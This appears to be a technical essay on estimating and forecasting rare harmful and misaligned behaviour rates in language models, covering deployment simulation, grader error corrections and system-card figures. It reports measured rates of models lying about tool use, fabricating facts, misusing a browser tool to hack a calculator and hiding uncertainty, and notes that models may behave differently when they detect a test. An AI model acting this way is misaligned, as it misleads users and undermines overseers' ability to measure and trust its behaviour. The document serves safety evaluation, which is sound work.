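| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
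| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times too high |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |

The forecast for fabricated facts has the largest additive error of the 20, at 195 per 100,000. The forecast for extremism is off by only 3.3 per 100,000, but a developer who relied on it would see three and a half times as many incidents as expected.

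### The record so far

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts with observed rates across three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The average error was a factor of 1.75. This seems to be a geometric mean, since the 20 published pairs of rates for GPT-5.4 have a geometric mean error of 1.75 and an ordinary mean of 2.6. A geometric mean gives a single large miss less weight than an ordinary mean does.

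For GPT-5.4, twelve forecasts were too low, seven were too high, and one was exact to the published precision. All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 2 were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

Assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did takes much less compute than running the simulation. For GPT-5.4, this baseline has a median error of a factor of about 1.53 and a geometric mean error of about 1.80, compared with 1.47 and 1.75 for the simulation. Its largest error is a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. The study's main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this baseline, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66).

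The test of this hypothesis doesn't use multiplicative error. It scores each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gives to the observed counts. For a rare event with true rate p and forecast p̂, the expected penalty, over and above that of a perfect forecast, is approximately

p × [ p̂/p − ln(p̂/p) − 1 ].

Because of the factor p in front, the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the score in a category with 300 incidents per 100,000 as in one with 3. Three categories therefore determine most of the result. The baseline did better on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and the simulation did better on lying about tools. The expression in brackets is the Itakura–Saito loss with the true rate and the estimate swapped, which also swaps the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. The penalty is 6.70p for a tenfold overestimate but only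 1.40p for a tenfold underestimate. The score is proper, but it is lenient toward underestimates, which matter most for safety.

The simulation had a smaller error than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the observed rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors the simulation, because the baseline's error is at least 1.5 by construction in those 11 categories. An evaluator also can't know before the release which categories will change that much.

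The simulation has a better record at predicting the direction of change, which is easier. It was right for 84% of changes of at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's existing evaluations use challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 large changes in categories those evaluations cover, the simulation got the direction right for 12 and the challenging prompts for 7. The challenging prompts produced no extremism in any of the models, so they could not show that its observed rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

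Challenging prompts also give poor estimates of rates, since users' prompts are rarely so provocative. Williams and colleagues converted the scores into rates with a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales, using three earlier models for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, they estimated a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4. The simulation scored better than these estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047).

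### When the forecasts were made

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until April 21, so the outcomes didn't influence the revised forecasts. However, the revised forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. Neither set of forecasts gave the main hypothesis significant support.

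After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the baselines. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 but should have been 267.7. With this number corrected, the average score favored the previous-rate baseline instead of the simulation. The other mistake had made the challenging-prompts estimates look worse than they were. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected comparison with challenging prompts shouldn't count as confirmatory, despite its p-value.

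### Different prompts or a different environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts have changed since the old conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. This gives three rates:

- A: GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2 conversations (the forecast)
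- B: GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.4 conversations
- C: GPT-5.4's observed rate in production.

The ratio A/B measures the effect of the older prompts, and B/C measures the effect of the environment. The full error is their product:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

If the old prompts double the estimated rate and the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck. The flaws can then go unnoticed until the next release, when the errors may no longer cancel.

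The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one in production, which they have since fixed. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a pipeline without access to future prompts.

However, the small effect of the prompts holds for successive models with similar uses. A new tool or a sudden change in what users ask could produce a much larger shift, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to such changes. Even with the same model, the median category's rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between neighboring deployments, although changes to system prompts may account for part of this. The check of the GPT-5.4 forecasts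 covered only days 7 to 21 after release, so it provides little evidence about later months.

### The largest miss

The forecast for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool described earlier, was 1.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 35.2. The absolute gap is

0.000352 − 0.000017 = 0.000335,

and the ratio is about 21. In a million replies, the forecast implies 17 incidents, and the observed rate implies 352.

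Sampling noise cannot explain a miss this large. With about 200,000 simulated replies, a smoothed forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three incidents. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three incidents runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below 35.2. Since the old prompts account for a factor of at most about 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. This is consistent with the behavior, which depends on how a tool works.

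A miss this large can occur even when the total-variation (TV) distance is small. If the simulation had differed from real traffic only by replacing 33.5 calculator-hacking replies per 100,000 with honest ones, the distance would have been 0.000335.

The actual distance was probably larger. In a separate test on GPT-5.2, a detector labeled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional test suites. The simulated conversations are therefore much harder for a model to recognize as tests, which removes one reason for it to behave differently. But if the probability of any event differs by 0.26 percentage points between real and simulated conversations, the TV distance is at least about 0.0026, apart from sampling error. Nearly all of the 20 observed harm rates for GPT-5.4 are smaller than that.

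### A discriminator at 49.5%

Tools are harder to simulate for coding agents, which read and change files over hundreds of steps. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's researchers used about 120,000 internal Codex sessions and had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They then gave a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one.

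With a basic tool simulator, the discriminator mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The discriminator's error rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

The result shows that the extra information removed most of the clues this discriminator had been using. It doesn't put an upper limit on the TV distance, because any trained discriminator can miss clues. There is reason to think this one missed some, since it did no better than chance even though the real and simulated continuations came from models that appear to misbehave at different rates. GPT-5.4 produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned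 in most categories in its simulations of this setting.

Rare behavior would also be hard for a perfect discriminator to detect. Given one response from each source, its accuracy is at most one half plus the TV distance, or 50.03% in the example with a distance of 0.000335. A score near 50% is therefore compatible with a forecast 21 times too low.

The 49.5% also comes from coding sessions, whereas the 20 forecasts are based on ChatGPT conversations, so it doesn't validate them. Using GPT-5.4 to simulate its own coding sessions gives more direct evidence. The simulated misalignment rates were roughly within the error bars of the rates in real internal traffic.

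### A threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

The researchers preregistered the claim that no new misaligned behavior would occur at or above about 2.9 per 100,000. This claim needed a different calculation because nobody could write a grader for new behaviors in advance. The researchers audited about 700,000 production conversations and assumed that the audit would find any new behavior that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 such behaviors. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them.

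Dividing the 5% among 10 behaviors leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is then the smallest rate at which a behavior has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

Pr( Binomial(700,000, θ) ≤ 9 ) ≤ 0.005.

For rare events, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 700,000θ. A Poisson variable with mean 20 is 9 or less about 0.5% of the time, so

θ ≈ 20/700,000 ≈ 2.86 × 10⁻⁵.

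The mean has to be 20 rather than 10 because a behavior expected to appear 10 times has a nearly 50% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

The calculation is sound, but it depends on the audit's assumed sensitivity. If a behavior had to appear 30 times for the audit to detect it, the expected count would have to be about 46, and the threshold would rise to 6.6 per 100,000. The evidence for the assumed sensitivity is that the audit would have detected calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. Calculator hacking was fairly common, however, and Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited.

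The threshold also describes what an audit of real traffic can detect after release. Before release, the simulation uses fewer conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one incident on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none.

### Public conversations as a substitute

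Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5-series models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Forecasts from the public conversations were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

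A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In that study, 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about 11. Because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. An estimate can show that a model meets a threshold only if it is less than a tenth of that threshold.

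The predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely related to agents and tools, including calculator hacking and lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report multiplicative errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure must come from a different kind of average than their other results, because they also give a mean error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, including these six. It is still plausible that the errors were larger for the agentic categories, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

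Outside evaluators also usually cannot read a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misalignment. Without it, the mean error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer doesn't show whether the model had doubts.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Deployment Simulation can only count behaviors that appear in the simulated replies. Jones and colleagues try to forecast rarer ones by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, even when it is tiny. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment.

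Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In a deployment with n prompts, Q(n) is a forecast of the worst-query risk. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the score rises in a straight line with ln n. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the size of the deployment.

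The straight line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln Q(n) by the same fraction, and therefore also the exponent when Q(n) is written as a power of ten. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the fraction is two thirds. The method then forecasts an exponent of −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000 prompts. The second forecast is a worst-query risk of about 0.017.

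The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives the straight line. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which error also falls predictably as training is scaled up. The analogy makes the line reasonable to try, but it doesn't prove that a given model's prompts follow it.

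The main test used requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. For efficiency, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

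The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were still all below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

Their forecast closest to a deployment harm rate is for aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error grew slowly, from a factor of about 14 for 10,000 deployment prompts to about 23 for 500,000. The method also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. The errors in the worst-case probability were much smaller, about 15% on average, but the method also had less far to extrapolate, because many of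 those probabilities were already large.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. They think the forecasts could extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and a line through ten points can be unstable. In the example above, if Q(100) had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have fallen from 0.017 to 0.003.

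The line can also underestimate risk by missing a separate group of dangerous prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment with 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores give no sign that these prompts exist. The line can overestimate risk too, because it always approaches a worst-query risk of 1 as n grows. If no prompt in the distribution can push the risk above, say, 1%, the forecast will eventually be too high.

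In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. Real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails, and the small rewordings discussed earlier can raise the rate of harmful outputs by orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another method keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed. At every token, they take a weighted average of the two models' logits, with a weight α that runs from 0 (the unsafe version) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate and extend it to α = 1.

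Suppose the blended model complies 20% of the time at α = 0.6, 2% at 0.7 and 0.2% at 0.8. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Measuring this rate to within 20% by direct sampling would take about 4.8 million responses, while measuring each of the three blended-model rates takes far fewer.

The straight line is an empirical finding with a partial explanation. If the model decides whether to comply at a single position, choosing between one token for refusing and one for complying, the log odds of complying are the difference between the two tokens' logits. Averaging the logits makes this difference exactly linear in α. At low rates the odds almost equal the probability, so the log of the rate is nearly linear too. This also explains why the fit works better when the researchers leave out rates above 50%, as they do.

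The line can bend when a response can be harmful in more than one way. In the earlier example, 80% of the model's harmful responses started with a refusal, but almost none of the unsafe version's did, so the blended models would mostly comply immediately. Even if the line predicted immediate compliance perfectly, the forecast would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the true rate of 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling from the unsafe version fails in the same way, but it keeps its lower bound from Markov's inequality, while the extrapolation has no bound in either direction.

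The experiment started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. It kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 tries, and split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. It also did better than importance sampling, but the importance sampling used the unsafe version as its proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

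Pernice and Aranguri measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than one from the group with none. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave this score unchanged. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, and they don't report how far the estimated rates were from the true ones.

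The size of the reference sample also limits which rates the experiment can test. A request with no compliance in 100,000 tries could still have a rate of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the experiment can't check a forecast of one in a million, the kind of rate that motivates the method. When fewer than two values of α produce any compliance, the procedure returns 10⁻⁶ by default. This happened for fewer than 1 request in 100, but it would probably happen more often with a safer model. The evaluator should report this default as a missing value instead of as an estimate.

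## Grader errors and the wording of a reported rate

So far, a response has counted as harmful if the grader labeled it harmful. In practice, an automated grader usually stands in for careful human reviewers. Williams and colleagues, for example, report the output of grader prompts that they validated but describe as possibly flawed: the prompts "may be imperfect". Let p now be the rate that careful reviewers would find if they read every response, and let g be the flagged rate, the probability that the automated grader labels a response harmful. Counting the grader's labels estimates g rather than p, however many responses the evaluator draws.

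### False alarms and missed harms

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Its recall, r, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The flagged rate is therefore

g = rp + f(1 − p),

and its error is

g − p = f(1 − p) − (1 − r)p.

When harm is rare, the first term is almost exactly f regardless of the exact value of p, so false positives cause an additive error. The second term is a fixed fraction of p, so missed harms cause a relative error.

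With a true rate of p = 10⁻⁵ and a false-positive rate of f = 0.1%, a million responses contain about 10 harmful ones. A grader that catches all 10 also flags about 1,000 harmless responses. About 99% of its flags are false, and the flagged rate is 0.00101, or 101 times the true rate. A sampler at a total-variation distance of 0.001 can raise the rate by the same amount. By contrast, a grader with a recall of 75% and no false positives gives a rate 25% too low for any p.

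*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where the team estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. The team therefore tunes its grader's prompts to lower the false-positive rate while limiting the loss of recall.

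Importance sampling doesn't remove false positives, because its expected value is g, the rate at which the grader flags the model's responses, for every proposal that covers the flagged responses. An unsafe proposal rarely produces ordinary refusals, so the estimate will usually miss false flags on refusals. But if the proposal often produces harmless answers that sound compliant, and the grader flags them, the estimate counts them as harmful.

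### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the first equation for p:

p̂ = (ĝ − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same formula for its open-ended tests.

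The correction works well when harm is common. If r is 0.75, f is 0.001 and the grader flags 8.5% of responses, the corrected rate is 11.2%. Doubling f would lower it only to 11.1%.

At p = 10⁻⁵, the same grader flags about 1,007.5 responses per million on average, and 1,000 of those flags are false. The number of flags has a standard deviation of about 32, so random variation hides the 7.5 correct ones. Even if the evaluator knows f exactly, the corrected rate is negative about 40% of the time.

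More responses reduce this noise, but the evaluator also has to measure f with human labels. Lee and colleagues' variance formula, rewritten for harm, is

Var(p̂) ≈ [ g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)².

Here n is the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people have labeled to measure f and r. For a rare harm, the factor p² makes the recall term negligible but does not reduce the uncertainty about f. Keeping the corrected estimate within 20% of 10⁻⁵ takes about 1.7 billion labeled harmless responses, even if n is unlimited. Without the grader, people could achieve the same accuracy by labeling 9.6 million ordinary responses.

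The denominator r − f is called Youden's index, J. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the standard error grows like 1/J, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting a corrected estimate. But a high J is not enough for rare harms, since the correction in the example is useless even with a J of 0.749.

Published corrections for grader error have produced rates below 0% and above 100%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a grader that looks for similar pairs of review comments wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. Any flagged rate below 3.2% therefore gives a negative estimate, which the study replaces with zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative rates in three of four cases on a dataset where only three human labels determined the grader's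 specificity (1 − f). In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. When a negative estimate of a harm rate is replaced with zero, the zero is not evidence that the rate is small.

The usual confidence interval can also mislead. *AuAu* and several of the other studies use a joint bootstrap, which resamples both the graded responses and the human-labeled ones. But if a labeled set of 1,000 harmless responses contains no false flags, neither will any resample of it, so the interval is computed as if the false-flag rate f were exactly zero. The data are consistent with an f as high as 0.003, which is 300 times a harm rate of 10⁻⁵.

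Prediction-powered inference instead starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the grader only to reduce noise in the estimate. Fiedler finds that it works better than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the grader is poor. But if the harm is rare, the sample may contain no examples of it. At p = 10⁻⁵, a random sample of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, the method has no correlation between the human and grader labels to use, and its estimate is zero.

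*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether p is below a threshold T instead of estimating p. It converts T into a threshold for the flagged rate, f + (r − f)T, and lowers it by a margin that covers the uncertainty in r and f. Its main illustration uses T = 25%. For T = 10⁻⁴, with the grader above and 10,000 labeled harmless responses, the converted threshold is 0.00107, and the margin of about 0.0005 lowers it to about 0.0006. A model that never produces harm would have a flagged rate of 0.001 and fail the test.

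Comparing two models is also risky because the grader may make different mistakes on each. Suppose both have a harm rate of 10⁻⁵, but f is 0.0010 for model A and 0.0011 for model B, perhaps because B explains its refusals at greater length. If the evaluator measures f on A and uses it for both, B's corrected rate will be about 14 times A's. Fiedler found a related problem on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where a shared calibration made the more accurate of two models look worse, with an interval that excluded a tie. The grader's J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

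Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased when the labeled set and the test set contain different shares of harmful responses, provided that the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is harmful. *Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this in a test against its own method, which became biased by up to 14 percentage points. This property matters for rare harms because it lets an evaluator measure the grader's recall on a set with a far higher share of harmful responses than the model normally produces.

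### Reviewing the flagged responses

Human review of every flagged response removes most of this problem. In the example, reviewers read about 1,000 responses per million and reject the false flags. The confirmed rate is then rp, and the evaluator no longer needs to know f. The only remaining error is the relative error from missed harms, which the evaluator corrects by dividing by r.

This assumes that the reviewers are right. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 1,000 false flags, they add 10 false harms to the 7.5 real ones. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 3 percentage points over a single reviewer. Hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers also helps. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more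 likely to agree with it.

Reviewing flagged outputs cannot reveal harms that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on a food-ordering assistant. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, there was nothing to review, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate was zero or below. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had never connected its notes to the pass-or-fail result. Recall therefore has to describe the whole pipeline, not just the grading model.

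Human annotators also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of the assistant's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

To measure recall, the evaluator can have people read a random sample of unflagged responses. But with p = 10⁻⁵ and r = 0.75, only one unflagged response in 400,000 is a missed harm. Known harmful responses, such as those from red-teaming, are easier to collect, but the grader may recognize them more readily, which would make the recall estimate too high.

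A third option is to review high-scoring unflagged responses more often and give them correspondingly less weight in the estimate. With Angell and colleagues' cut-off of 0.75, an unflagged response that scores 0.5 is more likely to be a missed harm than one that scores 0. Dobi and colleagues sample content this way, with risk scores from separate models, and find 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. In their simulations, relying too heavily on the scores made the interval 2.9 times wider, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

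### A full error budget

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000,000 responses, the grader flags 40 and reviewers confirm 30. Tests on known harmful responses put recall at 75%. The estimate is

p̂ = 30/(0.75 × 1,000,000) = 40 per million.

This equals the raw flagged rate only by coincidence, because the 10 false flags happen to match the estimated 10 missed harms.

The exact 95% interval for 30 confirmed harms is 20.2 to 42.8 per million. Dividing both ends by 0.75 gives about 27 to 57. If the test prompts may differ from deployment prompts by a TV distance of 0.001, the evaluator has to widen the interval by 1,000 per million on each side.

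| Stage | Estimate per million | Range per million |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 40 | 29 to 54 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 30 | 20 to 43 |
| Corrected for 75% recall | 40 | 27 to 57 |
| Deployment prompts within TV distance 0.001 | none | 0 to 1,057 |

The possible difference in prompts accounts for nearly all of the final range, and drawing more responses would not reduce that difference. A bound on ratios would narrow the range far more. If the evaluator could show that no prompt is more than twice or less than half as common in deployment as in the test, the range would be 13 to 114.

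The budget also treats the 75% recall as exact. If that figure comes from 30 flags on 40 known harmful responses, its 95% interval is about 59% to 87%. Combining the extremes of both intervals gives a range of 23 to 73 per million with at least 90% confidence, before any allowance for prompts. If the grader catches only 40% of the harmful responses that this model produces on its own, the best estimate is 75 per million.

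### What "0.01% harmful" can mean

A rate of 0.01% is 100 harmful responses per million. The true rates compatible with that figure depend on how the evaluator got it. The table assumes a perfect grader and, where sampling is involved, 95% confidence.

| Basis for the figure | True rates it allows, per million | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with relative error of at most 20% | 83 to 125 | more responses |
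| Estimate with additive error of at most 0.001 | 0 to 1,100 | more responses |
| Very large sample from a sampler within TV distance 0.001 | 0 to 1,100 | a closer sampler |
| No harmful outputs in 30,000 responses | 0 to 100 | more responses |
| Forecast with a median past error of a factor of 1.5 | 67 to 150 if the error is typical, with no guaranteed limit | a more realistic simulation |

If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the evaluator should write "below 0.01%", because the sample provides no evidence that the rate is near that figure. The last row uses OpenAI's record with Deployment Simulation. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would put the true rate at about 2,100 per million.

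That record also measures only how closely the forecasts match the rate of flagged replies. Williams and colleagues ran the same graders before and after release, so the forecasts and the observed rates contain many of the same grading errors. If most flags in a category are false, the forecast can match the observed rate closely while both are far from p. For GPT-5.4, the observed rate of extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, so most of those flags are correct only if the grader mislabels fewer than about 2.3 harmless replies per 100,000.

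### What a report has to state

A reader needs seven items to interpret a harm rate:

- the event, including the grader, its instructions and any cut-off score
- the prompt distribution, with its source, its dates and anything excluded
- the decoding settings, such as temperature, reasoning mode and system prompt
- the counts of responses drawn, flagged, reviewed and confirmed
- the interval, its confidence level and the method behind it
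- the grader's recall and false-positive rate, with the number of human labels behind each
- the sampler error, meaning any known or possible difference between the tested distribution and deployment.

For the worked example, the report could read: "We drew 1,000,000 responses at temperature 1 to prompts sampled from March traffic. The grader flagged 40, and reviewers confirmed 30 as usable weapons advice. Assuming the grader's recall is 75%, we estimate a rate of 40 per million on these prompts (95% interval 27 to 57, exact binomial). If deployment prompts differ by up to 0.001 in total variation, the deployment rate could be from 0 to 1,057 per million." An appendix would describe the grader's instructions and how the evaluator measured the grader's recall.

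### Two system-card rates

Developers publish rates like these in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Williams and colleagues reprint several from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, including an unsafe rate of 0.0% for non-violent wrongdoing. They state the event and say that the prompts are the challenging ones described earlier. Their table omits the number of prompts and any interval, and they don't report the graders' recall or false-positive rate.

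The missing count matters because 0.0% could mean no unsafe answers or any rate below 0.05%. If it means none in 300 prompts, the upper bound on the true rate is 1%. The observed production rate in the same table, 11.4 per 100,000, would also round to 0.0%. For harassment, the card's rate was 21.0% and the production rate was 63.4 per 100,000, about 330 times lower. Neither card figure can be used as a deployment rate, although readers could easily mistake 0.0% for one.

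The second figure comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the card's appendix, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of single-turn requests that violated Anthropic's usage rules, so the harmful rate is 2.16%. The harmless rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6. The figure alone specifies the event and the type of prompt, but not the other five items. It also depends on the mix of topics, and according to the summary, Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances since earlier cards.

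Anthropic's older *Claude 4 1 System Card* shows why the missing items matter. It gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless rate of 98.76% ± 0.29%. If ± 0.29% is a 95% margin, it corresponds to about 5,600 independent responses, and if it is one standard error, about 1,460. The harmful rate was 1.55% with standard thinking and 0.94% with extended thinking, so changing only the reasoning mode changed the rate by a factor of about 1.6.

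Grader error could be just as important for Mythos Preview. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, false positives make up almost half of the 2.16%. The gap between the two models could also come partly from the grader treating their refusals differently. At rates this high, the Rogan–Gladen correction is practical because about 9,500 human-labeled harmless answers would measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. But even a perfectly corrected rate would apply only to a set of deliberately harmful requests. To forecast incidents from it, the evaluator would also need to know how often users send such requests and how often the model answers ordinary ones harmfully.
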